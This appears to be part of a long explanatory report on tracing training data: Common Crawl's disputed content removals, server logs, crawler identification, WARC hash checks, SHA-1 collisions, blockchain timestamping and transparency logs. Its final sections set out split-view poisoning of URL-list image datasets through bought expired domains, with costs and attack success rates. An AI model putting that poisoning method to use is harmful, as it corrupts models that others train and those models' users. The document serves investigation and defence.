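Some publishers had been told that their content was being deleted. The *New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and a *Times* spokesperson said that November that Common Crawl had complied. In December 2024, Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights-holders, that about 50% of its members' content had been removed. Other publishers were told 50%, then 70%, then 80%. Reisner still found large numbers of the articles in the archive, and no sign that Common Crawl had modified any of its content files since 2016. At least one publisher had concluded from the search tool that its content was gone.

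Common Crawl replied on the day the article appeared. In *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, denied that the organization had lied to publishers. He wrote that WARC files are immutable and that editing them after publication would break their integrity. Common Crawl instead leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and makes them "inaccessible through our public tools and indices". Skrenta argued that the search tools are built for efficient searching and cannot confirm for legal purposes that a page has been removed. A "no captures" result, he wrote, reflects "how indices are generated, not what is stored internally".

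Both sides agree that the pages stay in the files and that the search tools do not show them, which is what matters to an investigator. They disagree about whether Common Crawl misled the publishers. Skrenta wrote that nobody at Common Crawl had claimed the removal was instantaneous or complete, and a lawyer's letter that gives a figure of 50% is consistent with that. But if the files cannot be edited, it is unclear what the percentages measured, and the reply does not address them.

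Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that the News/Media Alliance, a trade group for newspapers and magazines, wrote to Common Crawl on 29 April 2026 on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today. The Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* lists the demands, which include removing content whenever a publisher asks and changing the terms of use to prohibit AI uses of the archive.

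In June a second trade group, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a letter demanding that it stop collecting and sharing members' protected content and remove what it already had, according to Tobitt (2026) in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. Search Engine Land's *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training* lists the Associated Press, the *New York Times* and NPR among the group's members. In the letter, the group alleged that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was following instructions, then said much later that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it. The group's lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter, and the dispute appears to have had no public resolution by early December 2026.

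### Checking the files

If the index has no entry for a page, the investigator should first check whether Common Crawl may be hiding the page's domain. The organization publishes a registry of everyone who has sent it a legal request to opt out. Tobitt notes that one entry alone, from the News/Media Alliance, covers more than 900 news websites. The investigator can learn very little from a "no captures" result for a domain in the registry, or for a large, well-known site that seems to be missing from years of crawls.

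The next step is to search the downloaded files directly, which is slow but possible. For the March 2025 crawl, the compressed sizes were:

| Files | Size | What a search could find |
|---|---|---|
| CDXJ index | 0.21 TiB | Listed captures, without relying on the online search tool |
| WET | 7.27 TiB | Addresses and extracted text |
| WAT | 18.33 TiB | Addresses, response headers and links |
| WARC | 96.67 TiB | Everything the crawler stored |

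The downloadable index takes the least effort to search, but it may leave out the same domains as the online tool. WET files are usually the best place to look next, because each record contains a page's address and text, and the whole set is less than a tenth the size of the WARC files. They won't contain text that the extractor dropped, so failing to find a passage there doesn't prove that Common Crawl has no copy.

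If someone noted the file name and offset from the page's index entry before the entry disappeared, the record should still be at that position, because the files have not changed. A public training corpus built from Common Crawl may also contain the page, which would show that the crawler had fetched it.

If the publishers get their pages deleted from the files, this evidence will be lost, so an investigator who finds an important capture should save a copy of the record immediately.

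### What a server log shows

A web server normally keeps a log of the requests it receives. Site owners can use it to find fetches that no public archive records, including those by AI companies' own crawlers. Take the invented help site from the previous section, which Common Crawl captured with the bad firewall advice on 18 July 2026 at 13:27 UTC. The matching line in its log might look like this:

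```
198.51.100.24 - - [18/Jul/2026:13:27:04 +0000] "GET /router-reset HTTP/1.1" 200 18342 "-" "CCBot/2.0"
```

The line begins with the IP address, the numerical address of the visitor's connection. The time follows, then the page requested, the status code and the number of bytes sent. The last item is the *user agent*, the name the visiting program uses to identify itself.

Server logs can show why Common Crawl has no copy of a page. Status 403 means the server refused the request, and 429 means the crawler had sent too many requests in a short time. If the logs show no requests from CCBot for the page in a given month, the crawler probably never tried to fetch it that month.

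The log does not record what the page contained. To find out what the server sent at 13:27, the owner needs an old version of the page from a backup or the site's editing history. The byte count can help match the request to a version, but compression changes the count, and a site that serves different pages to crawlers may have no saved copy of the crawler's version.

Server logs also have practical weaknesses. Many sites delete them after a few weeks, long before anyone notices a problem with a model. Times may be in the server's local time zone rather than UTC. If a site uses a content delivery network, a service that answers requests from copies held around the world, the site's own logs may not include the requests that the network answered, and the owner would need the network's logs too.

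A log is also a plain text file that its owner can edit, which matters if the owner is under suspicion or wants to show that an AI company took their work. When a log line matches a Common Crawl capture to within a second or so, each record supports the other. If nothing else confirms a log line, the reader has to trust whoever kept the log.

### Working out who made the request

The user agent is the easiest part of a request to fake, because the visiting program can send any text it likes. Skrenta points out that CCBot identifies itself by name, but any other scraper can use that name, perhaps to get into sites that allow Common Crawl. An AI company's crawler could also identify itself as an ordinary browser. Counts based on user agents are therefore rough at best.

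The IP address is harder to fake. The server sends its reply to that address, so a visitor who gave someone else's would normally never receive the page. Several operators, including Common Crawl, OpenAI and Google, publish the IP address ranges their crawlers use. If a visitor claims to be CCBot and its address is in Common Crawl's published range, the claim is probably true. If the address is outside the range, the visitor may be an impostor.

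The ranges change, though, so the investigator needs the list as it stood on the date of the request. A current list could make a genuine visit from 2024 look fake. The Wayback Machine may have an older copy.

It is also much easier to confirm a crawler's stated identity than to identify an unnamed visitor. If a request comes from an Amazon cloud address with an ordinary browser's user agent, any of Amazon's many cloud customers could have sent it. An AI developer that crawled through a contractor or under a false name would leave this kind of trace, and the site owner could not tell whose it was.

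Signed requests offer stronger proof. The crawler's operator publishes one of a pair of linked cryptographic keys and keeps the other secret. The crawler uses the secret key to sign parts of each request, such as the name of the site and an expiry time, and the site checks the signature with the published key. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, so the proof does not depend on IP addresses.

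The underlying method, HTTP Message Signatures, became an internet standard in 2024. In 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began letting bots identify themselves with these signatures, and OpenAI started signing requests from its ChatGPT agent. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has also taken up bot authentication, which Common Crawl lists among the topics at the task force's 2025 meeting in Madrid.

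Signatures will mostly help future investigations, because older requests generally have none. Signing is voluntary, so an unsigned request may still be genuine. Ordinary log settings do not save signatures, so a site owner who wants to prove later who visited has to record the signature, the signed parts of the request and the public key that was valid at the time.

### Recognising a dataset download

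Sometimes the pattern of requests in a server log is more informative than any single line. Carlini and colleagues used such patterns to find people downloading image datasets that are distributed as lists of URLs, which means each user must fetch the images themselves. They had bought expired domains that the datasets still pointed to, and their servers received about 15 million requests a month. Most of these came from search engines, general crawlers and other visitors unrelated to the datasets.

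To pick out the downloads, the researchers looked at all the requests from one IP address over a period and applied two rules:

- **Recall:** the address requested at least 90% of the dataset's URLs on the domains that the researchers controlled.
- **Precision:** at least 50% of its requests to those domains were for URLs in the dataset.

Suppose a dataset lists 200 images on the researchers' domains. Someone who requests 190 of them and 60 other files has a recall of 95% and a precision of 76%, and counts as a downloader. A general crawler that requests the same 190 images and 2,000 other files has the same recall but a precision of about 9%. A visitor who opens three of the images fails the recall rule.

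For CC-3M, a dataset of about three million captioned images, the filtering reduced the number of apparent downloaders from 2,401 IP addresses to 64.

The rules do not use the user agent, so a false name would not defeat them. But they assume that each downloader uses a single IP address. If a company spread the work over hundreds of machines, each one would fail the recall rule, so the true number of downloads may be higher. The method also needs many listed URLs, preferably on unrelated domains. If an owner has only one listed image, anyone who opens it has a recall of 100%.

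### A fetch does not mean a stored copy

Even a logged request from a known crawler shows only that the server sent a reply. The connection may have failed partway, or the crawler may have cut the page short or discarded it. The fetch may also have had nothing to do with training. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot to collect training material and ChatGPT-User to open pages at a chatbot user's request. Someone who mistook a ChatGPT-User request for a GPTBot request could wrongly conclude that a page had been collected for training.

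With Common Crawl, an investigator can follow a log line to the stored capture and check its bytes. Commercial crawlers, including those of AI companies, don't allow this check. Zhang and colleagues chose to study Common Crawl because these crawlers "publish neither what they fetch nor what they store". If the only trace of a suspect page is a GPTBot request in the owner's log, the investigator would need OpenAI to say whether it kept the page.

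## Checking that an archived copy has not been altered

An investigator with a stored capture needs to know whether its bytes are still the ones the crawler stored. A faulty disk or an interrupted download may have damaged the file, and a copy that came from someone else may contain deliberate changes. The hashes in the WARC record detect most accidental damage, but they are much weaker against someone who can edit the record itself. Ruling out such edits requires evidence from outside the archive.

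### What the two digests cover

IIPC's *The WARC Format 1.0*, a specification from a consortium of national libraries and web archives, divides every record into a header, which the crawler writes, and a content block, which holds what the server sent. Neither digest covers the whole record:

| Part of the record | Block digest | Payload digest |
|---|---|---|
| WARC header, with the capture date, page address and server's IP address | Not covered | Not covered |
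| The server's headers | Covered | Not covered |
| The body of the page | Covered | Covered |

Someone could change the capture date from 2026 to 2024 (the first row) and both digests would still match. The URL index also lists the date and address, so a careful forger would have to change the index too.

The specification makes both digests optional and recommends no particular hash method, so each stored digest starts with the name of its method. Common Crawl's digests start with "sha1:", followed by 32 letters and digits, because Common Crawl writes the 160-bit SHA-1 hash in Base32, which stores 5 bits per character. Most hashing tools print SHA-1 as 40 hexadecimal characters instead, so the same hash can look different in two programs.

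### Recomputing the payload digest

To check that an archived page has not been altered, the investigator has to hash the body again. Comparing the digest in the record with the one in the index doesn't test the page, because both are stored values.

Common Crawl uses warcio, a free Python library, in its tutorial on the Escopete page. In the tutorial's small WARC file, the server's response begins at byte 1,023. On a Linux computer, the first command below extracts the body and the second hashes it and converts the result to Base32:

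```
warcio extract --payload whirlwind.warc.gz 1023 > extraction.html
openssl dgst -sha1 -binary extraction.html | base32
```

If the copy is intact, the result is RY7PLBUFQNI2FFV5FTUQK72W6SNPXLQU, the digest in the index.

Software can also check a whole file. When its check_digests option is on, warcio tests each record as it reads it. According to its source code, Warcat, another WARC tool, reads the name of the hash method, decodes the stored digest, hashes the block or payload with the same method, and reports whether the two digests match.

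### Why a sound record can fail

A hash mismatch does not prove tampering, because Common Crawl's own files contain at least one fault that can cause a mismatch. In the August 2018 crawl, Common Crawl wrote an extra line break between the server's headers and the page, and gave a content length that was wrong by two bytes. A program that includes the extra bytes in the body, or cuts the body short, will get the wrong hash. *Caveat user*, a page of notes on a tool that validates web archives, describes a related problem in which the tool cannot reach the payload if the content length is missing or invalid.

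Copying a record into a new file can also cause verification to fail. dlazesz (2020), in *Block digest verification fails on some copied record*, reported that warcio copied records from a year-old archive without any error, but some of the copies then failed verification. The block digest is more fragile than the payload digest because it also covers the server's headers. If a program adds or removes a single space in those headers, it changes the block digest but not the payload digest.

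Some tools add digests that the crawler never wrote. In *warcio recompress adds "WARC-Payload-Digest" to records without understanding them*, acidus99 reports that recompressing a file with warcio can insert a payload digest into records that had none. The inserted value appeared to be a hash of the entire block. The report covers metadata records and some request records rather than captured pages, but it is a good reason to work from the original file.

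Compression can also make an unaltered copy appear to have changed. Some archives store a page compressed, as the server sent it, and compute the digest from the compressed bytes. Hashing the decompressed page therefore produces a different digest.

The most common mistake is probably to hash a page as an archive's website displays it. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) reports that the hash can change because of the archive's changes for display, caching, or randomly generated content. This makes it hard to tell an archive's legitimate changes from malicious ones. *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* (2021) loaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 public archives 39 times over 14 months. The same archived page did not always produce the same result, and at times every sampled page from a particular archive was unavailable.

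If a check fails, the sensible response is to download the record again from Common Crawl and test the payload digest first. If the new copy passes, the fault was in the old copy or in how someone handled it.

### Forged matches and prepared pairs

SHA-1 has a known weakness, and how much it matters depends on who wrote the page.

To alter a page that another person wrote without changing its SHA-1 hash, someone would need to find a *second preimage*, a different page with the same hash. Trying pages at random would take around 2¹⁶⁰ (about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸) attempts. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a practical shortcut, so a matching payload digest is still good evidence that an outsider has not rewritten the page.

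An author who controls both pages has a much easier task, because they can keep adjusting a harmless page and a harmful one until their hashes match. Such a match is called a *collision*. Finding one for SHA-1 by brute force would take about 2⁸⁰ attempts, but researchers have found shortcuts that need only about 2⁶³. In 2017 a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin demonstrated an attack that works even when the two files begin with different content. They put the cost at about $45,000 in rented processing time.

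If the suspect wrote the page, the main threat is a collision attack. The owner of the invented help site could prepare two router guides with the same SHA-1 hash, one with the bad firewall advice and one without. They could serve the bad version to the crawler and later present the clean one, citing the matching hash as proof of innocence.

The stored WARC record would expose this trick, because it contains the page the crawler received. The trick becomes a real problem if the record is gone and only the index line remains, or if someone has replaced the stored page with the other page that has the same hash. A collision also leaves traces. Both files need a stretch of random-looking data, which an author might hide in an HTML comment or an embedded image, and free software can detect signs of the known attack methods.

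An investigator should therefore compute a SHA-256 hash as soon as they retrieve a record. SHA-256 does not share SHA-1's weakness, so the investigator can use the new hash to detect later changes to the record, but not changes made before the hash was computed.

### Evidence from outside the archive

Even with a perfect hash method, anyone who controls both a file and the hash stored beside it can change the page, compute a new hash and replace the old one. The altered record then passes every check described so far. Common Crawl says that it never edits published files, but no one can confirm this from the files alone.

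The remedy is to store a copy of the hash somewhere the archive doesn't control. A *timestamp attestation* is outside proof that a hash existed by a given date. If the archive later changes the page, the new hash will not match the attested one.

One way to get an attestation is from a time-stamping authority, an organisation that signs the hash together with the time on its own clock. Users have to trust the organisation and the secrecy of its signing key. If someone steals the key, earlier timestamps can become unreliable as evidence.

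Another way is to put the hash in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that grows by one block roughly every ten minutes. Thousands of computers hold copies, and rewriting an old block would take an enormous amount of computing power. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026), a draft technical specification, says that a valid timestamp proof shows the data existed before a particular block. Although Fassbender's company runs a timestamping service, the draft also says that the proof does not show who created the data, when they created it, or whether a log contains everything it should.

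The clock time is also approximate. Bitcoin miners, who assemble the blocks, choose each block's time within limits, and can set it up to about two hours ahead of the actual time. One block from 2011 has a time about two hours earlier than that of the block before it. This hardly matters in a dispute about months or years, but it would matter if the question were which of two edits came first on the same afternoon.

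Fassbender notes that EU law presumes that the date and time on a "qualified" electronic timestamp are accurate. A Bitcoin timestamp does not receive that presumption by itself, but a record can have both kinds of timestamp.

### How a hash tree works

Putting billions of separate hashes into a blockchain would be slow and expensive. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, combines them into one. Here is how it works with four blocks of data, where H means "compute the hash of":

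1. Hash each block separately, giving h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair: h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄).
3. Join those two results and hash them again: root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄).

Only the root needs a timestamp. Someone who later wants to prove that block 3 was part of the collection supplies the block along with h₄ and h₁₂. The checker hashes block 3 to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂, without needing to see the other three blocks. If the result equals the timestamped root, block 3 has not changed.

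Each extra level doubles the number of blocks that the tree can hold, and adds only one hash to the proof. For a collection of about 134 million blocks:

2²⁶ = 67,108,864

2²⁷ = 134,217,728

The tree needs 27 levels, so about 27 hashes link any one block to the root. With SHA-256, each hash takes 32 bytes, so the whole set takes 864 bytes.

OpenTimestamps, a free service, gathers hashes from many users into another tree and places that tree's root in a Bitcoin transaction. The proof file lists all the steps from the original data to the Bitcoin block, so a user who keeps it can check the timestamp without contacting the service.

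Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* describes an early large-scale use, in which project leader Peter Todd timestamped 750 million of the Archive's files. Todd argued that timestamps help people investigating a file's origin by ruling out many of the ways someone could have faked it.

### Timestamping Common Crawl

In October 2026 two developers, Yağmur Şahin and Arthur Edelstein, announced that they had done the same for Common Crawl. Project Timestamper's *Timestamping a giant record of the Web* (2026) covers 339 billion captures made over 18 years. Handling each capture separately would have taken far too long, so the developers relied on Common Crawl's existing page hashes and its index, which groups entries into blocks of up to 3,000. They hashed about 134 million of these blocks in a few weeks and timestamped the hashes in a single batch through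 OpenTimestamps. The attestation dates from 26 September 2026.

Anyone can check a capture with one command, which takes a few seconds and downloads a few hundred kilobytes. The announcement gives a sample check of the English Wikipedia's home page. Its output confirms these links:

- The capture, made on 15 September 2026 at 15:52:54 UTC, is in the crawl CC-MAIN-2026-39.
- The block of index entries that lists it has an attestation in Bitcoin block 968,666, dated 26 September 2026 at 09:35:20 UTC.
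- The SHA-1 hash of the stored page body matches the digest in the index.

The WARC digests do not cover the capture date or address, but the index entry includes both. Because the index entry is linked to Bitcoin, changing either one now would break that link.

Checking the page itself still depends on SHA-1. According to the announcement, there is proof that each page existed "byte for byte", but the hash tree contains index entries rather than pages, and the digest in each entry is a SHA-1 hash. If an author had prepared two versions of a page with the same SHA-1 hash before the crawler arrived, both would pass the check. Computing a stronger hash for every page would require reading all 10 petabytes of the archive again. The payload digest also leaves out the server's headers, so the attestation does not protect them.

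The timestamp shows that a record existed by 26 September 2026, and its usefulness as evidence depends on when a dispute began. Suppose the bad firewall advice is discovered in November 2026. The first suspect capture of the invented help page dates from 18 July, so its index entry would have been in the archive for 70 days when the attestation was made. The site's owner could not plausibly claim that someone doctored the capture in response to the investigation.

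The evidence is weaker for older captures. The index dates the Escopete capture to 18 May 2024, but the attestation was made more than two years later. A false entry inserted in 2025 would have received the same attestation. Better evidence would be a copy of the index that someone downloaded in 2024 and can date independently, or a training corpus published that year with the same text and capture time.

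The timestamp also does not show that the website served the page, because a record that Common Crawl had made up could have a timestamp too. There is no sign that Common Crawl has done this, but a sceptic would need a separate source, such as a Wayback Machine copy or the site's server log.

An attestation can also make a privately saved record more useful. If Common Crawl deletes a publisher's pages, anyone who kept a copy of a record could hash it and show that it matches an entry that existed in September 2026. This works only if the index files included the entry at the time. Common Crawl hides some publishers' pages from its search tools, and if it had also left them out of the index files, the attestation would not cover them.

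The developers hope to keep timestamping new crawls. Timestamping each crawl soon after its release would leave little time to alter a record unnoticed. For the Wikipedia capture, that period was 11 days.

Common Crawl had planned something similar with a blockchain company. In December 2024, Constellation Network (2024) announced the launch of a custom blockchain, which it described as an "immutable" archive of internet data. Four months later, Common Crawl (2025) described a more modest plan to publish its checksums on the blockchain, which can reveal a change to a file but don't preserve the file. Common Crawl expected delivery later that year but does not appear to have announced that the work is complete.

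### Public logs of dataset entries

A timestamp can show that a dataset has not changed since a certain date, but not that everyone received the same dataset. A dishonest maintainer, or a hacker who has taken over the maintainer's account, could give most users a clean version and send one AI developer a poisoned one. Each version could have its own valid hashes and timestamp. Publishing image hashes with a list of web addresses doesn't solve this, because the maintainer could change the hashes in one user's list too.

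Carlini and colleagues proposed a public log to expose this kind of deception. They modelled it on Certificate Transparency, which protects the digital certificates browsers use to confirm a website's identity. Hundreds of organisations can issue certificates, and a mistaken or corrupt one could issue a certificate for somebody else's site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where site owners can look for any they did not request.

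For an image dataset, each log entry would contain an image's web address, caption and hash. A user's software would reject any entry that was not in the log. The maintainer could then poison one developer's copy only by publishing the poisoned entries in the public log. Carlini and colleagues also thought a log would help people find wrong captions and expired addresses. They thought publishers of snapshot datasets could use one to show that all users had received the same corpus.

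The log also needs protection, since its operator could show different versions to different people. Certificate Transparency uses a hash tree, and the operator regularly publishes its signed root so that users can compare the roots they have received. A short proof, built from hashes in the tree, shows that a newer version of the log only adds to an older one.

Someone also has to check the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a tool that monitors a log of software signatures and alerts developers when a new signature appears for their package. A dataset log would need similar monitoring, but it is harder to judge whether one of five billion captions is malicious than to recognise a software release you didn't make.

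No public log of individual dataset entries appears to be operating as of early December 2026. The closest working system is Sigstore, a free framework that signs software and records the signatures in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it for AI models, partly so that a company would notice if a rogue employee released a model under its name. NVIDIA's NGC software catalogue adopted model signing in July 2025, according to Sigstore.

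Signing has been slower to reach datasets than models. Google (2025) named dataset signing as a future goal of its work on model signing. A talk at SciPy (2025) described extending the same project to datasets, with one manifest holding the integrity information for all the files, and *Sentry* (2025) presents a research design for authenticating both datasets and models. If a maintainer signed two versions of a release this way, both signatures would appear in the log, which would be a warning sign. Users would still need both versions of the dataset to see which entries differed.

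Project Timestamper does part of what a log would do for Common Crawl. It provides one public set of hashes for the index, so a user who received a different version of an index block could discover the mismatch. The set covers a single date and has no built-in way to add entries, but it shows that the scale is manageable.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a related kind of record for training itself, a signed, append-only log of the data used at each step of a run. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With the log, training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Their system can check whether a model trained on a particular item, but it covers one developer's run and does not reveal whether other developers received different data.

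*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that anyone keeping a record based on hashes also has to decide what counts as the same item. Searching a log for a hash could confirm that a dataset contains one exact version of the firewall advice, but it would miss a copy with an extra comma.

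## Checking datasets that are lists of web addresses: content hashes and split-view poisoning

Many image datasets are lists of URLs and contain no images. An investigator who has the list and knows that a developer used it may still not know which images the developer downloaded. The best evidence is a hash of each image from when the dataset was built, which the investigator can check against the developer's copy. Several large datasets now have such hashes. But websites often change their images for ordinary reasons, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of poisoning.

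### How a list and its images come apart

In the notation of Carlini and colleagues, each entry in the list is a pair (url, c), where c is the caption or label. The builder receives an image x from the address at time t, and a developer receives an image x′ at time t′. In split-view poisoning, someone replaces the image at a time t̂ between the two downloads:

t < t̂ < t′

The attacker controls the image but can't change the caption in the published list. To teach a model that a snake is a garden hose, for example, the attacker needs an address whose caption already mentions a garden hose. The attacker doesn't have to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every request after t̂ returns the new image.

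Developers who finished downloading before t̂ are unaffected, so one of the first things to establish is when the developer downloaded the dataset. This may be a range of dates, since a large download can take days. LAION-5B took seven days on ten machines, according to the documentation for *img2dataset*, a widely used download tool.

Expired domains make the swap easy. Owners lease domain names for limited periods, and if an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and choose what to serve at every image address under it. An attacker could also break into a site or tamper with unencrypted traffic, and a site's original owner can change its images at any time.

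The caption may be much older than the builder's download. *DataComp* (2023) describes CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion images with captions. Its builders took the addresses and captions from Common Crawl releases from 2014 to 2022, then downloaded the images between December 2022 and March 2023. They tried about 40 billion addresses and obtained 16.8 billion images, or 42%. If a domain changed hands between the crawl and the download, the builders may have received a replacement image, and comparing their copy with a later one would show no change.

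### What an attacker could have bought

Carlini and colleagues examined ten image datasets released between 2010 and 2022. They looked up every domain in each dataset four times, from two data centres in both May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if none of the lookups found a record of it. They then checked which expired domains were for sale.

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in every dataset for less than $60 a year. That is 330 of the 3.3 million images listed in CC-3M and about 41,000 of the 408 million listed in LAION-400M.

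Older datasets were generally more exposed. Expired domains accounted for 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, but only 0.29% of those in the English part of LAION-5B, from 2022. But even a new list could be vulnerable. The researchers tested COYO-700M on the day it came out, 30 August 2022, and found that about 0.1% of its 747 million images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. The builders had spent nearly a year collecting the dataset, which gave some domains time to lapse.

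These small shares could be enough to affect a model. In their own copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-recognition model on the altered copy. The original images were all on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify a chosen image. A second attack, which aimed to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

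The expired domains that the researchers bought returned only error messages. According to the server logs, the researchers could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

### Publishing a hash for each image

The defence is to add a content hash of the original file x to each entry in the list, h = H(x), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The developer's software hashes the downloaded file x′ before any resizing and discards the image if H(x′) differs from h. This rejects any image that someone swapped after the maintainer computed the hash, provided the maintainer publishes the list honestly.

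The hash has to be computed from the image itself. One version of LAION-5B included hashes of each address and caption, but these stay the same whatever the server returns, so they can't be used to detect a swapped image.

CommonPool's entry identifiers are easy to mistake for image hashes. Each identifier is computed from the entry's address and caption. It has 32 hexadecimal characters, the same length as an image hash made with MD5, an older method. CommonPool stores its image hashes in a separate field and makes them with SHA-256, which produces 64 characters.

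The date when the maintainer computed the hash also matters. LAION, the non-profit that publishes the LAION datasets, hashed the LAION-5B images in March 2023 in response to the poisoning study, but the dataset draws on Common Crawl data up to September 2022 (LAION, 2024). LAION does not specify whether it hashed saved images or downloaded them again. If it downloaded them again and someone had swapped an image in January 2023, the hash would match the replacement.

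Carlini and colleagues report that nobody had saved LAION-400M's original image files, so the hashes now published with it presumably come from a later download. A match with one of these hashes would show only that the image hasn't changed since it was hashed, which may have been well after the dataset's builder first saw it.

The study refers to SHA-256 for the LAION-5B hashes, but LAION refers to MD5 and SHA-1. MD5 is even weaker than SHA-1 against an author who prepares two files with the same hash, but both are still useful against a stranger who buys the domain later.

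### Which datasets have image hashes

When Carlini and colleagues began contacting maintainers, only PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes of their images. CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B then added them. The table shows what is available for these and some later datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Means of checking the images |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | Image hashes, added in version 1.2 |
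| FaceScrub | 2014 | Image hashes |
| CC-3M | 2018 | Image hashes, added after the study |
| LAION-400M and Conceptual 12M | 2021 | Image hashes, added after the study |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | Image hashes, computed in March 2023 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes |
| MMC4-FF, RefinedWeb and OBELISC | 2023 | No image hashes when the study's authors checked |
| CommonPool | 2023 | SHA-256 image hashes from the start |
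| Re-LAION-5B | 2024 | The hashes computed for LAION-5B |
| Public Domain 12M | 2024 | Copies of the images themselves |

Re-LAION-5B is a cleaned version of LAION-5B. LAION withdrew the original in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected child abuse images. LAION identified 2,236 links for removal, without opening any of them, by comparing its stored hashes with lists from child protection organizations and the Observatory.

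An investigator can also hash a suspect image and search the list for other addresses that returned the same file. This finds only exact copies.

Re-LAION-5B contains 5.5 billion pairs, all from the original list. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* describes each LAION entry as an image file's hash and web address. People still download the list. LAION's page for one English subset on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face shows 1,781 downloads in a month.

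Newer lists do not always follow this practice. LAION's *Open by default* describes LAION-BVD, a list of 1.3 billion video addresses, but does not mention hashes. Exact hashes would be harder to use for video, because platforms often re-encode files and offer several versions of each.

Some dataset builders avoid the problem by distributing the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose maintainers can do this because they believe the images are in the public domain. Its contents can still change, since the maintainers may replace an image with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. An investigator would therefore need to know which version the developer used.

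*ScatSpotter* (2024), which presents a dataset of photographs for detecting dog waste, takes another approach. It publishes each version under a *content identifier*, an address computed from the content, so the July 2024 and April 2025 versions have different identifiers. A request for that address "can never resolve to the wrong content", but it works only while at least one computer is still sharing the data. Copyright and storage costs rule out both approaches for most lists of billions of images.

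### Whether the developer checked the hashes

Even if a list has hashes, the developer may not have used them. PubFig and FaceScrub had no official download tools, so Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular third-party scripts for each. Only one script per dataset could check the hashes, and the PubFig script required users to run a separate program to do so.

The researchers later added an option to check hashes to *img2dataset*, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. The option is off by default. DataComp's instructions for downloading CommonPool direct users to a script that runs *img2dataset*, and do not mention checking hashes. The investigator would therefore need to see the developer's script and settings to tell whether hashes were checked. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports that CommonPool had more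 than two million downloads by July 2025.

By default, *img2dataset* also helps investigators by computing a SHA-256 hash of each raw image and saving it with the image's address, original dimensions and download status. The tool then resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels and saves it as a new JPEG file. CommonPool's script also blurs faces by default. The file on the developer's disk will therefore almost never match the published hash, even if the download was perfect.

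Even without the raw image, an investigator can compare hashes if the developer saved the image's hash. For example, one record in *laion samples*, a small public extract from a LAION download, lists an image's original size as 125 by 125 pixels and its MD5 hash as 59aae929f9301e379112cdf7c84887a9.

However, both hashes have to use the same algorithm. A SHA-256 hash from the developer can't be compared with an MD5 hash from the list unless someone still has the raw file and can compute the other type of hash from it.

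Some download tools check that each file arrived complete, which doesn't show whether its content has changed since the dataset was built. *Theia* (2026) describes a project that used such a check when it rebuilt 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a list of labelled disaster and accident photographs. The check kept partial downloads and error pages out of the dataset, but a complete file could still be a different picture from the one the original builders labelled. When a download failed permanently, the software took another address from the 1.7 million remaining, so two teams using this method on different dates could end up with different sets of images.

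In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners published *AI Data Security*, a guide to protecting AI data. According to BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI*, the guide repeats the $60 figure and recommends hash checks and regular re-scraping by dataset curators.

Re-scraping keeps a list current, but it can complicate an investigation. If a maintainer downloads a swapped image and publishes its new hash, later users will get a match. Only the older list of hashes will then reveal the change, so maintainers need to keep it.

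### Why most mismatches are innocent

Carlini and colleagues had a copy of CC-3M from 2018, and in 2023 they downloaded the images from the same addresses again. The results show how often ordinary images change:

- Original images: 3.3 million
- Still online: 2.9 million
- Online with a matching hash: 1.1 million
- Online with a different hash: 1.8 million

A developer who discarded every mismatch would have kept only a third of the dataset, which is a strong reason to leave the check off. The *img2dataset* documentation also warns that some images that fail the check are still good and have only "been slightly changed by the websites".

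Suppose an attacker had poisoned 0.01% of CC-3M, or 330 images, and all of them were online in 2023. Every one would fail the check, but so would about 1.8 million others:

1,800,000 ÷ 330 ≈ 5,500

Only about one in 5,500 images with mismatched hashes would be poisoned. Without the check, an online image picked at random would have about a one in 8,800 chance of being poisoned (2.9 million ÷ 330). An image with a mismatch is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to be poisoned as one picked at random.

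A match is much more useful, because it lets the investigator rule out a later swap.

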